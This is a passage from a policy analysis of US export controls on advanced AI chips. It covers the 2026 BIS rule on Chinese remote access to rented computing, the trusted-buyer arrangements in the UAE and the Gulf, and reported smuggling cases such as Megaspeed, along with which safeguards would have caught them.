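An operator therefore reaches the limit at its 334th B200, or 42 servers. Because BIS set the threshold in TPP, the number of chips an operator can rent out will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the abolished control on model weights. But BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes far less computing power than training. The threshold of 757 H100s is also low compared with BIS's earlier plans. A National VEU holder at the first quarterly ceiling for 2025 could have passed it by renting out 2% of its chips.

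TPP measures speed, which makes it an awkward measure of rented computing. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s all year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for an afternoon exceeds it, even though the first company does thousands of times more computing.

It is also unclear whether to add together the chips that different customers rent. BIS's summary refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, their combined 1,000 chips would exceed the threshold, though none would come near it alone. A cautious operator would use the combined total.

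### Linked data centres and later changes of use

Spreading a customer over several buildings does not always keep an operator under the limit, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese tenant that uses 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta as one system therefore has 800, whereas neither site is over the limit if they run separately.

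Most large cloud companies connect their sites because customers want their service to continue when one building fails. The firm therefore suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep computing power for customers from D:5 and Macau separate from the rest. It also regards the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS in comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

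The rule affects operators most directly when they change how they use chips they already have. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. No chips cross a border, and the original supplier is not involved. BIS still requires whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, to get a licence, even if that party had no part in the original sale.

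This works because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. BIS can therefore control the renting of chips while formally regulating what happens to the hardware, and a Thai company may need permission from the US government to accept a customer.

The same reasoning does not apply inside the United States, where a sale to a local data centre is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. In *No Red Flags*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese company could therefore have more freedom with chips in Virginia than with the same chips in Johor, although American officials can inspect a site in Virginia much more easily.

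### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. It said these systems did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption benefits Chinese retailers and video apps that serve foreign customers using data centres near those customers, as well as the operators that host them.

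Operators would find it difficult to check whether a customer is obeying a restriction on how it uses rented chips. A recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, and some newer ones have a similar design. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s to rank products, it could train a chatbot on them overnight. The operator can see how busy the chips are and how much data moves in and out, but it may learn little about the purpose from the customer's encrypted files. It could ask for a description of the work, write the restriction into the contract and look for signs of large training runs, but a determined customer could still lie.

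### Services that already existed

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS requires them to have the licence by then, not just to have applied for it, or "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions could be a severe penalty for an operator that has to buy new chips every year or two to remain competitive.

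Lawyers mainly dispute what these operators were allowed to do before. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users "contestable". An operator could argue that it built its business on BIS's advice, given to the industry twice, that cloud services were outside the EAR. BIS could reply that its opinions were about the service, and that it never promised a supplier could ship chips for any tenant. The operator seems to have the better case for chips it bought and rented out openly before November, provided that neither it nor its owner was Chinese and the work broke no other restriction.

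Companies with questions also face an unusual problem in finding out what the drafters meant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

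Chinese companies expect the rule to affect their existing leases. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started leasing it, and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, as ABC News reports. According to Nanos and colleagues, some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips before February, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

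### What operators and suppliers have to check

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 or Macau. For an operator, that means finding out at least:

- the tenant's legal name, where its headquarters are and who owns it, up to the top of the chain;
- how much computing power it will have, in TPP, at all linked sites;
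- whether it will use that power itself, resell it or do work for someone else;
- what it will run, if it wants to rely on the exception for recommender systems.

A tenant may gain a new owner or a new group of customers after the contract begins, so the operator also needs the tenant to report such changes. The supplier must decide whether to trust the operator's checks. It can ask the operator for a written assurance and a breakdown of capacity by customers' home countries, but it will seldom see the tenants' own documents.

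Nvidia was already pressing its customers before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the company's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. Operators that buy from Nvidia have to satisfy both this quota and BIS's threshold. If the quota applies to capacity, the two limits affect different operators. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers and meet Nvidia's quota, but that would be more than six times BIS's threshold. A company with 1,000 could rent 700 to Chinese customers and stay under the threshold while failing to meet the quota.

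### The conditions on H200-class chips for China

BIS had asked for checks on remote users ten months earlier, when it eased its review of exports of H200-class chips to China. The applicant must list remote users, and the Chinese company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties, such as those restricted under part 744 of the EAR (Federal Register, 2026), from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis explains that the exporter must require the recipient to screen its own customers and end users, particularly for names on American lists of prohibited parties and for links to foreign militaries.

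The conditions also cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its supplier ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the country.

| | Headquarters test | Section 744.24 | H200-class conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Any foreign country | Any foreign country | China or Macau |
| Whose identity matters | The company receiving them | The data centre's customers | The recipient and its remote users |
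| Concern | A parent or headquarters in D:5 or Macau | The same, above 12,000,000 TPP | Prohibited parties and military ties |
| Main checks | Supplier checks the recipient | Operator and supplier check the tenants | Recipient checks its own customers |

The two 2026 rules treat an ordinary Chinese company very differently. A games developer in Hangzhou with no military ties might be an acceptable remote user of H200s in Beijing. If it wanted 800 H100s in Malaysia, its nationality alone would trigger section 744.24. BIS could still grant a licence in either case, but the KYC conditions are meant to exclude particular customers, while section 744.24 is based on suspicion of all large customers from the listed countries.

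The checks in Beijing are also harder for BIS to verify, because they depend on a Chinese company's screening of Chinese customers and American inspectors have limited access in China. There may be little to inspect for now, since ABC News reports that Nvidia says it is no longer shipping the H200.

### Hard cases

A broker in Singapore might rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator and resell the capacity to Chinese AI companies. The operator's only direct customer is Singaporean, but BIS counts indirect access, so chips serving the broker's Chinese customers count toward the threshold. If 600 chips serve those customers, their combined TPP is about 9.5 million, which is under the threshold. Moving another 200 to them would exceed it. The operator might not find out unless the contract requires the broker to report such changes. It might still have "knowledge" in the legal sense if it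 had seen the broker advertising in Chinese or noticed that most logins came from China.

A Chinese-founded AI company with a parent in Singapore is harder to classify. The founders' nationality does not decide whether section 744.24 applies. If the parent actually runs the business from Singapore and has no company above it, the control appears not to cover the tenant, even if some of its engineers log in from Shanghai. It would cover a London subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if all the subsidiary's staff were British.

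Companies can register in Singapore while their executives and most of their staff remain in China, so an operator should not rely on the registered address to establish where the headquarters are. The founder may also live in Beijing and personally own 60% of the Singapore parent. A person has no headquarters, so this stake may not by itself trigger the licence requirement, but BIS expects operators to look for this kind of control by someone in a D:5 country. The operator should at least ask who makes the decisions and whether a sister firm in China will get the results.

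When a customer splits an order among several providers, each sees only its own part. A company in Beijing could rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Each operator would provide about 7.9 million TPP, giving the company about 23.7 million in total. If the sites are not linked, the arrangement seems to stay outside section 744.24. The company could run a different experiment at each site, or use all three to serve a finished model. It might also connect the sites with its own software, and they could then begin to look like linked data centres without the operators knowing.

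If a customer rents from three operators, only someone with all three customer lists could spot it. Under the January 2025 design, National VEU holders would have sent BIS their customer lists every six months, and officials could have noticed the same name on several lists and asked how much computing power that customer was using. Section 744.24 puts the burden on the operators, which have no right to see one another's records and have commercial reasons not to share them.

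When a tenant is a joint venture, it can be hard to tell whose company it is. If a Chinese technology group and an Emirati investment fund each own half of an AI company headquartered in Abu Dhabi, the company may have no single ultimate parent. If the fund held 51% instead, it would look like the parent, but the Chinese group might still appoint the chief executive, supply the engineers and hold a veto over major decisions. To establish who controls the tenant, an operator would need to read the shareholders' agreement as well as the share register.

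Even if the venture passes the headquarters test, BIS covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. If the venture uses 1,000 H100s to train a model and gives the model to its Chinese shareholder, the operator may be providing computing power "for" that shareholder, even though nobody in China logs in. The same could be true of an independent Malaysian laboratory that trains models to order for a Chinese client. Read broadly enough, "for" would cover almost any AI service that a Chinese company buys, so BIS will have to specify how working for a Chinese company differs from selling it a product.

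## Trusted-customer treatment without the formal status

In May 2026, BIS's list of validated end users still named no data-centre operator, but the US government had already licensed large purchases of AI chips by companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In July it let named buyers in the Emirates receive chips without a licence, and in November it exempted American companies from a licence requirement it imposed on five other countries. Like validated status, these arrangements favour some buyers over others, but officials do not always check the buyer first.

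### American companies in five countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS gave shipments already in transit a conditional 30-day grace period and will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

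The rule contains no country-by-country evidence of the diversion risk that BIS cites, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. A government that wants its country off the list has to guess what to fix.

The American company can qualify for the exclusion as either the ultimate consignee or the end user, as Morrison Foerster explains, and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers only to "certain reporting requirements". The rule amends part 743 of the EAR, which covers special reporting, so a supplier would probably find there what to report and when.

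Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives two orders, each for 1,000 H100s to be delivered to Johor. One comes from an American cloud company founded last year and the other from a Malaysian telecoms group that has followed US export rules for 20 years. The server maker can ship the first order and report it, but it needs a licence for the second. The exclusion applies even if BIS has never examined the American company.

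Nationality is relevant because an American parent has managers, money and records within reach of US courts, so BIS can investigate and fine it far more easily than a company in Malaysia. But BIS cannot tell from nationality how a company guards its data centre, how secure its network is or who its customers are, which is the kind of information BIS wanted from applicants for the Data Center VEU.

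The exclusion is more generous to American companies than the Universal VEU would have been. A Universal holder could have kept no more than 7% of its computing power in Malaysia, while BIS mentions no limit in its summary of the exclusion. Companies from partner countries are worse off. A Japanese company with a site in Johor could have applied for Universal status, but its suppliers now need individual licences.

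As BIS's summary is worded, either an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent is enough. A Singaporean group might therefore be able to buy servers for Johor through a subsidiary headquartered in California. A Chinese group could not do the same without a licence, because the older test based on the ultimate parent would still apply. American operators are also still subject to section 744.24, which restricts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

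Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. EconoTimes reports that Singapore's government is discussing the rule with US officials and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies and other legitimate businesses there "trusted access" to chips. The government has not said what that would involve, but the United Arab Emirates has already negotiated something similar.

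### Licences for companies in the Gulf

BIS allowed two American cloud companies, Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the Emirates before it approved any Emirati company, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions". In 2024, Microsoft had announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

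In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced licences for G42 itself and for Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The GB300 is at least as fast as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, so the minimum for each company is:

**35,000 × 36,000 = 1,260,000,000**

That equals about 80,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a National VEU holder could have had 100,000 in one country by the end of 2025, while all buyers relying on ordinary licences would have had to share 50,000 until 2027. BIS was therefore using ordinary licences for purchases as large as those the earlier rule had reserved for validated companies.

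The Gulf licences also seem to include some of the earlier rule's conditions. The government said they would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Morgan Lewis observes that many of the AI Diffusion Rule's controls survived as terms of particular deals. US export law generally keeps the details of licences confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 or Humain has to screen its technicians, name its customers or let American inspectors count its chips.

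These licences covered a limited quantity of chips, and a company that wanted more would need another licence, so for suppliers they were not a substitute for validated status.

### The approved list for the Emirates

BIS went further in July 2026 with a rule naming companies in the Emirates that can receive AI chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an "entity-specific approval framework", a description that also fits validated status. The list is in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR, which is easy to confuse with Supplement No. 8 to part 748, which describes what goes in an application for validated status.

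The same rule moved the Emirates into a group of countries that enjoy more licence exceptions. Some press coverage therefore described advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country, a description that Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips and made exceptions for three kinds of recipient, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

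- **The Emirati government:** its agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **Two Emirati companies:** G42 and Core42, a cloud company that is part of the same group.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

A fourth kind of treatment applies to MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi. Its suppliers still need licences for chips and servers, but BIS intends to look favourably on their applications.

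For suppliers, the list works much like the General VEU. Any supplier can use a company's approval for any number of orders, and BIS set no quantity limits in the supplement. The approval is broader than validated status in that it covers an American company's subsidiaries without naming them or their sites. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, and said it had included the column only to help exporters identify the companies.

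Resellers and forwarding agents do not have to be on the list, but the ultimate consignee and every end user do. If an unlisted company in Dubai buys servers and leases them to Google, which runs them, the seller needs a licence because the Dubai company takes delivery as the ultimate consignee. Under the same arrangement in Johor, Google's role as end user might be enough to avoid the licence requirement. In the Emirates, BIS applies its usual definition of end user, so a bank that only rents computing power from Google should not have to be on the list.

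The restrictions on end users and end uses still apply after approval. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) gives the example of chips used to train AI models on behalf of Chinese companies, when the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier that knows of such a purpose needs a licence even if the buyer is Microsoft.

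Other companies can ask to join the list by sending BIS an advisory opinion request, as they would for validated status. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. This process protects less against hasty or political decisions than the End-User Review Committee, where the Defense and Energy departments also vote and any member can block an approval.

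The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have become "U.S. companies" by then, they keep their trusted-customer treatment; otherwise they must apply like anyone else. BIS did not define "U.S. companies." Moving a headquarters to the United States would make the company's managers and records easier for American courts to reach, but it would not make the servers in Abu Dhabi more secure.

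The November rule makes it less certain that the strongest chips are still controlled when they go to the Emirates. In July BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement to keep controlling them, but in November it rescinded that requirement. Morrison Foerster describes the replacement as covering the D groups and the five added countries, but the Emirates had left the D groups in July. BIS probably kept a separate requirement for the Emirates, since otherwise an unlisted company in Dubai could receive H100s more easily than one in Singapore. A supplier should check the amended section 742.6 before relying on this.

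### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also wants to sell complete AI systems abroad. Miller & Chevalier report that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full "technology stack", from chips to models and applications, to countries that join an American-led AI alliance. An executive order that month told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose export packages. The department would choose some of these packages as priorities for federal help, such as loans and loan guarantees.

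A chip designer, a cloud company and an AI developer might form a group to offer a foreign ministry a data centre and its software. The group's proposal must show how it will comply with American export controls and policies on end users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm warns companies not to assume that the government's enthusiasm for exports means an end to the controls.

Selection for the programme does not replace an export licence. Officials who have already chosen a package may be inclined to process its licences quickly, which would help because BIS has been slow. But the order gave the chosen groups no right to a faster decision. Sellers propose the package, and the foreign data centre that receives the chips may get no lasting status of its own.

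### How the arrangements compare with validated status

The Data Center VEU appears in the table as BIS designed it in January 2025.

| Arrangement | Who is vetted? | Are the criteria public? | What is reported? | Who can withdraw it? | Can a newcomer apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU | The operator and its sites | Yes, in detail | Chips held and, for National holders, customers | End-User Review Committee, by majority | Yes |
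| Exclusion for American companies | Nobody | Yes, the location of the headquarters or parent | Transactions, by the supplier | BIS, by changing the rule | No need if American, no route if not |
| Emirates list | The recipient, if it applies | Only in general terms | No reports under the list itself | BIS, with no published procedure | Yes |
| Gulf licences | The recipient, as part of a sale | General licensing policy only | Whatever the confidential conditions require | BIS | Yes, through a supplier |
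| AI Exports Program | A group of sellers and its package | Partly | Whatever its export licences require | Commerce Department | Yes, as part of a group |

The Emirates list comes closest to validated status, but its criteria are much vaguer. For the wider set of goods that listed companies can receive, BIS says it will weigh American security and foreign policy interests, along with the applicant's record and ability to comply, but it gives no separate test for AI chips. It also did not explain how it chose the first ten companies, so a cloud provider in Dubai cannot tell from their selection what it would have to prove.

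The lack of a published reporting duty is just as important. The supplement for the Emirates does not require anything like the Data Center VEU's half-yearly inventories, although G42 may have a similar duty under its earlier licences or the agreement between the two governments. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates, who could visit a data centre if the local authorities cooperate.

### The case for negotiated deals, and against them

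Negotiated deals have less of a speed advantage than they seem to. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a company in the Emirates, the same time the End-User Review Committee has to decide on a validated end user. Those 30 days start only after talks between the governments have mostly finished. The United States and the Emirates agreed on their AI framework in May 2025, and G42 received its licence six months after that agreement and its place on the list 14 months after it.

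The deals give Washington more leverage. It can ask a government for investment, better export controls or military cooperation in return for chips, whereas a company applying alone can promise only its own good conduct. In explaining the July rule, BIS cited the Emirates' help against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its system for controlling sensitive trade. Only the last is very relevant to whether the chips will be diverted. Miller & Chevalier see a wider shift towards using export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

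Officials can also fit the terms to a particular buyer. They can limit a licence to 35,000 chips or give a company nine months to change its structure, instead of applying one set of ceilings to every operator outside the partner countries. This is an advantage when companies differ as much as Microsoft and a new state-backed firm. But tailoring does not require a separate deal, because the Data Center VEU of October 2024 already allowed BIS to write special conditions into each approval letter.

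The main drawback is unequal treatment. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cautions that some commercial companies in the Emirates may gain little in practice from the July rule. Other companies can apply, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes, but they must win the approval that G42 and Core42 had from the start. A company in Brazil has no comparable list to join. Its best hope may be that its government makes a deal with Washington, which has little to do with how well the company guards its servers.

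Validated status also had this problem, since the Data Center VEU depended on assurances from the host government and BIS kept some conditions in confidential letters. But BIS published the questions that every applicant had to answer, so a rejected company could at least compare its application with those requirements, and Congress could ask whether an approved company had met them. Nobody outside the government can check G42 or Humain against their conditions in this way.

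The deals also haven't given their beneficiaries much certainty. The list gave G42 and Core42 just under nine months of licence-free access, less time than it usually takes to build a large data centre. Samsung and SK hynix face similar uncertainty because they now depend on annual approvals for their Chinese factories, although they once had the formal status.

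## How chips are diverted and what validation would catch

BIS is not known to have validated any data-centre operator, so there is no track record of how well the status protects AI chips. The next best evidence comes from chips that prosecutors say reached China through other sales. For each route, we can ask whether vetting the recipient, requiring an inventory or visiting the site would have exposed the scheme. Much of what follows is still allegation, and the main American case has not gone to trial.

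### How many chips reach China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate of about 140,000 is more than a National VEU holder could have installed in one country by the end of 2025, although some of the smuggled chips were probably weaker than an H100.

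The range is wide because nobody can count the shipments directly. CNAS inferred the scale from evidence including China's long history of smuggling American technology and the strong incentives to smuggle AI chips that outperform those Chinese companies can buy legally. It also noted that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect. The median is therefore an informed guess, and a policy that only makes sense if the true number is close to 140,000 would have weak support.

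Smuggling seems to have grown. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, CNAS thought in late 2023 that the volume was fairly low but expected larger operations later. In 2024 three American news organisations found widespread evidence of banned chips entering China. The incentive to smuggle increased again in April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

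Prosecutors in one criminal case allege that a single group diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If each server held eight chips and cost $300,000 to $500,000, that would be about 8,000 to 14,000 chips in roughly three weeks, close to the bottom of CNAS's range for all of 2024. If the allegation is true, the bottom of that range is probably much too low for 2025.

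### Which safeguard fits which route

Diversion can begin at several points in the supply chain. The table shows how each part of validated status could help catch it, assuming the company involved had applied for that status.

| What goes wrong | Vetting the recipient | Site inventory | On-site review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared end user is false | Could expose a company with no suitable data centre | Easy to falsify | Works if inspectors test the machines |
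| A reseller supplies someone else | Excludes the reseller as a recipient | Useful only if the real user files one | Useful only at the real user's site |
| Chips leave after delivery | Little help | Shows the loss if the count is honest | Works if inspectors check individual chips |
| The recipient changes hands | Works if the company reports the change | No help | Little help without ownership records |
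| The recipient rents to a prohibited user | Could expose known customers | No help, as every chip is present | Little help without customer records |

### A false end user

The most detailed allegations come from a case in New York. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, two of the three defendants worked for an American server manufacturer, one as a co-founder and senior vice president and the other as a manager in Taiwan. The third was a broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, identifies the co-founder's company as Super Micro.

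In the alleged scheme, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 ordered servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for delivery to China. To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly sent the manufacturer false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, although prosecutors do not say that all of them went to China.

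A company like this would have struggled to fake the technical detail in an application for data-centre status. At the prices assumed above, $2.5 billion buys between 5,000 and 8,300 servers. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts when busy, so running them all would take 50 to 83 megawatts, plus cooling, and officials could ask to see the contract for that power.

Paper reports would have been less useful once the company had approval. The manufacturer's report of sending the servers would have matched Company-1's report of receiving them, because the servers did arrive before they left again.

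Inspections are more complicated. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies meant to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. They allegedly used some in an August 2025 audit at a rented warehouse and later staged some of them again to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, the broker and another man allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the copies while surveillance cameras filmed them. The prosecutors did not say whether the Commerce inspectors believed what they saw.

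If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading labels is not enough to detect diversion. An inspector would need to see the machines running and compare the chips' electronic identities with the supplier's records. The annual security assessment that BIS designed for Universal and National holders would have been a harder test than the warehouse audit, because the assessor had to test working systems, which dummy servers do not contain.

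On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes his companies as fronts that hid orders meant for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The co-founder is awaiting trial, while Shao and the manager from Taiwan are fugitives. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the department said one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. A front company would not have had to mention its owner's other businesses in an ordinary purchase order, but an applicant for validated status had to disclose its owners and any dealings with the Chinese military. The applicant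 could still lie, but officials would have had a signed statement to check against intelligence.

### Resellers and onward movement

In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers from the United States. The government said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but that it did not know their final destination, Fortune (2025) reported that June. Local media linked the case to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but the minister responsible did not. He said in March that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip rather than a request from another country (Fortune, 2025).

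In 2024 Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro, which build its chips into servers, to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Each resale makes that check harder. Oreskovic reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that diversion probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer".

Validated status would block a common route for diversion, in which the supplier knows the distributor but relies on it for information about the other parties. A distributor could handle goods bound for a validated data centre, but it could not choose a different buyer.

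Nobody in the Singapore case had a reason to apply for validated end user status, because American suppliers did not generally need a licence to send AI chips there at the time. Under the five-country licence requirement of November 2026, such a sale would now need a licence from BIS unless the recipient qualified as an American company.

Chips can also be diverted after the recipient installs them. Tom's Hardware reports that American authorities have found cases of companies removing accelerators from servers after an inspection. The servers could stay in their racks, so an inventory that counts servers would miss the removal. Checking chip-level serial numbers is better, as long as someone reads them from the hardware.

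The six-month interval between inventory reports is another weakness. The alleged diversion of $510 million worth of servers took about three weeks, so a company could receive a shipment and send it to China before its next report was due. A surprise visit or automated daily checks might catch this, but the next report would reveal it only if the company told the truth.

### The questions about Megaspeed

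The case of Megaspeed, which was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, involves several possible failures. As of 9 December 2026, no court had found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the December charges were against individuals rather than the company. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said that it follows American and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The American and Singaporean investigations are continuing (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

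Senator Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed's owner was outside China and that the company had no shareholders there. These statements could both be true if the business changed hands. If Megaspeed had applied for data-centre status, which requires ownership disclosures, officials would at least have asked about the spin-off before it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. In an ordinary sale, the supplier had to investigate the owner itself, and Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed was legally qualified to buy.

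American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, Tom's Hardware reports. This is probably the clearest case for a site inventory. An operator that had to list its chips by site would have to either admit that some were missing or claim to have put them in a building that lacked the power to run them. Officials could check for this mismatch without visiting, which they could not do for most of the other signs of diversion in these cases.

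Nvidia visited Megaspeed, but Huang testified that the company was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect some boxes, and that Nvidia then put it on a no-sell list (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). A customer can refuse a supplier's inspector and lose only that supplier, whereas a validated company has agreed in advance to let in American officials and could lose its validated status if it refused.

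According to Huang, Nvidia decided in July 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, while Nvidia and the US government have given the date as June. Either way, Megaspeed received the chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to a Bloomberg finding reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Some may have come from orders already under way, or from server makers and dealers that Nvidia did not control. If Megaspeed had been on a public list of validated companies, every supplier could have seen its removal at once. They could still have shipped to countries where no licence was needed, however, so BIS would have had to use the Entity List as well.

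BIS was slow to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. US investigators had been looking into possible diversion since May 2024, and American and Singaporean officials had inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to a Commerce and Justice department statement summarised in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS did not list Megaspeed and six other companies until 23 November 2026. Other departments had wanted the listing for months, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that this is not a finding that they had diverted chips.

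The End-User Review Committee, which made that decision, also decides on validated status. More intrusive checks would have given its members better evidence sooner, but would not have made them act on it. Most of the delay here seems to have come after officials became suspicious.

Finally, some of the chips may never have gone to China. Cherney of Reuters, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that chips Megaspeed had sent to Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely. A site inventory would not have revealed this remote use, which was not necessarily illegal until BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026.

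### Buyers outside the scheme, and trusted buyers inside it

A company that exists to smuggle chips has little reason to apply for a status that invites inspectors. It can buy through ordinary channels, and if exports of AI chips to a country need no licence, officials may never see the order. Validation does not examine companies that never apply, but it can give licensing officers more time to find smugglers by taking large, legitimate operators out of the queue.

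Validated status could also make a company a more attractive target for smugglers. A corrupt purchasing manager there could divert more chips than a counterpart at an unknown company whose orders officials examined. The New York case is relevant even though Company-1 had no such status, because the alleged organisers included a co-founder of an established American manufacturer and allegedly used their positions to get the orders through. BIS could vet a company thoroughly and still miss an employee who began cheating a year later.

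Diversion is harder to detect when a validated company legitimately buys large numbers of chips. A start-up that bought 2,000 chips would be missing a quarter of them if 500 were diverted, but a company with 100,000 could blame the same loss on routine failures and repairs. Inspectors would need to check replacements and disposals at least as carefully as new deliveries.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, has proposed approving companies that handle chips before they reach the final user. Its paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends a certification programme for chip distributors and a requirement to use preapproved logistics companies, which would report to BIS. Digital waybills (shipping documents) would make forged paperwork less useful. These measures would address the resellers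 and repackers that validation of the final user mostly misses, but they would also give BIS more trusted companies to supervise. CSIS warns that smugglers combine several tactics, so certifying distributors would not help much if the final customer were fake.

### Too few inspectors

BIS verifies end use through pre-licence checks before it approves a sale and post-shipment verifications afterwards. Validated status relies heavily on checks after delivery.

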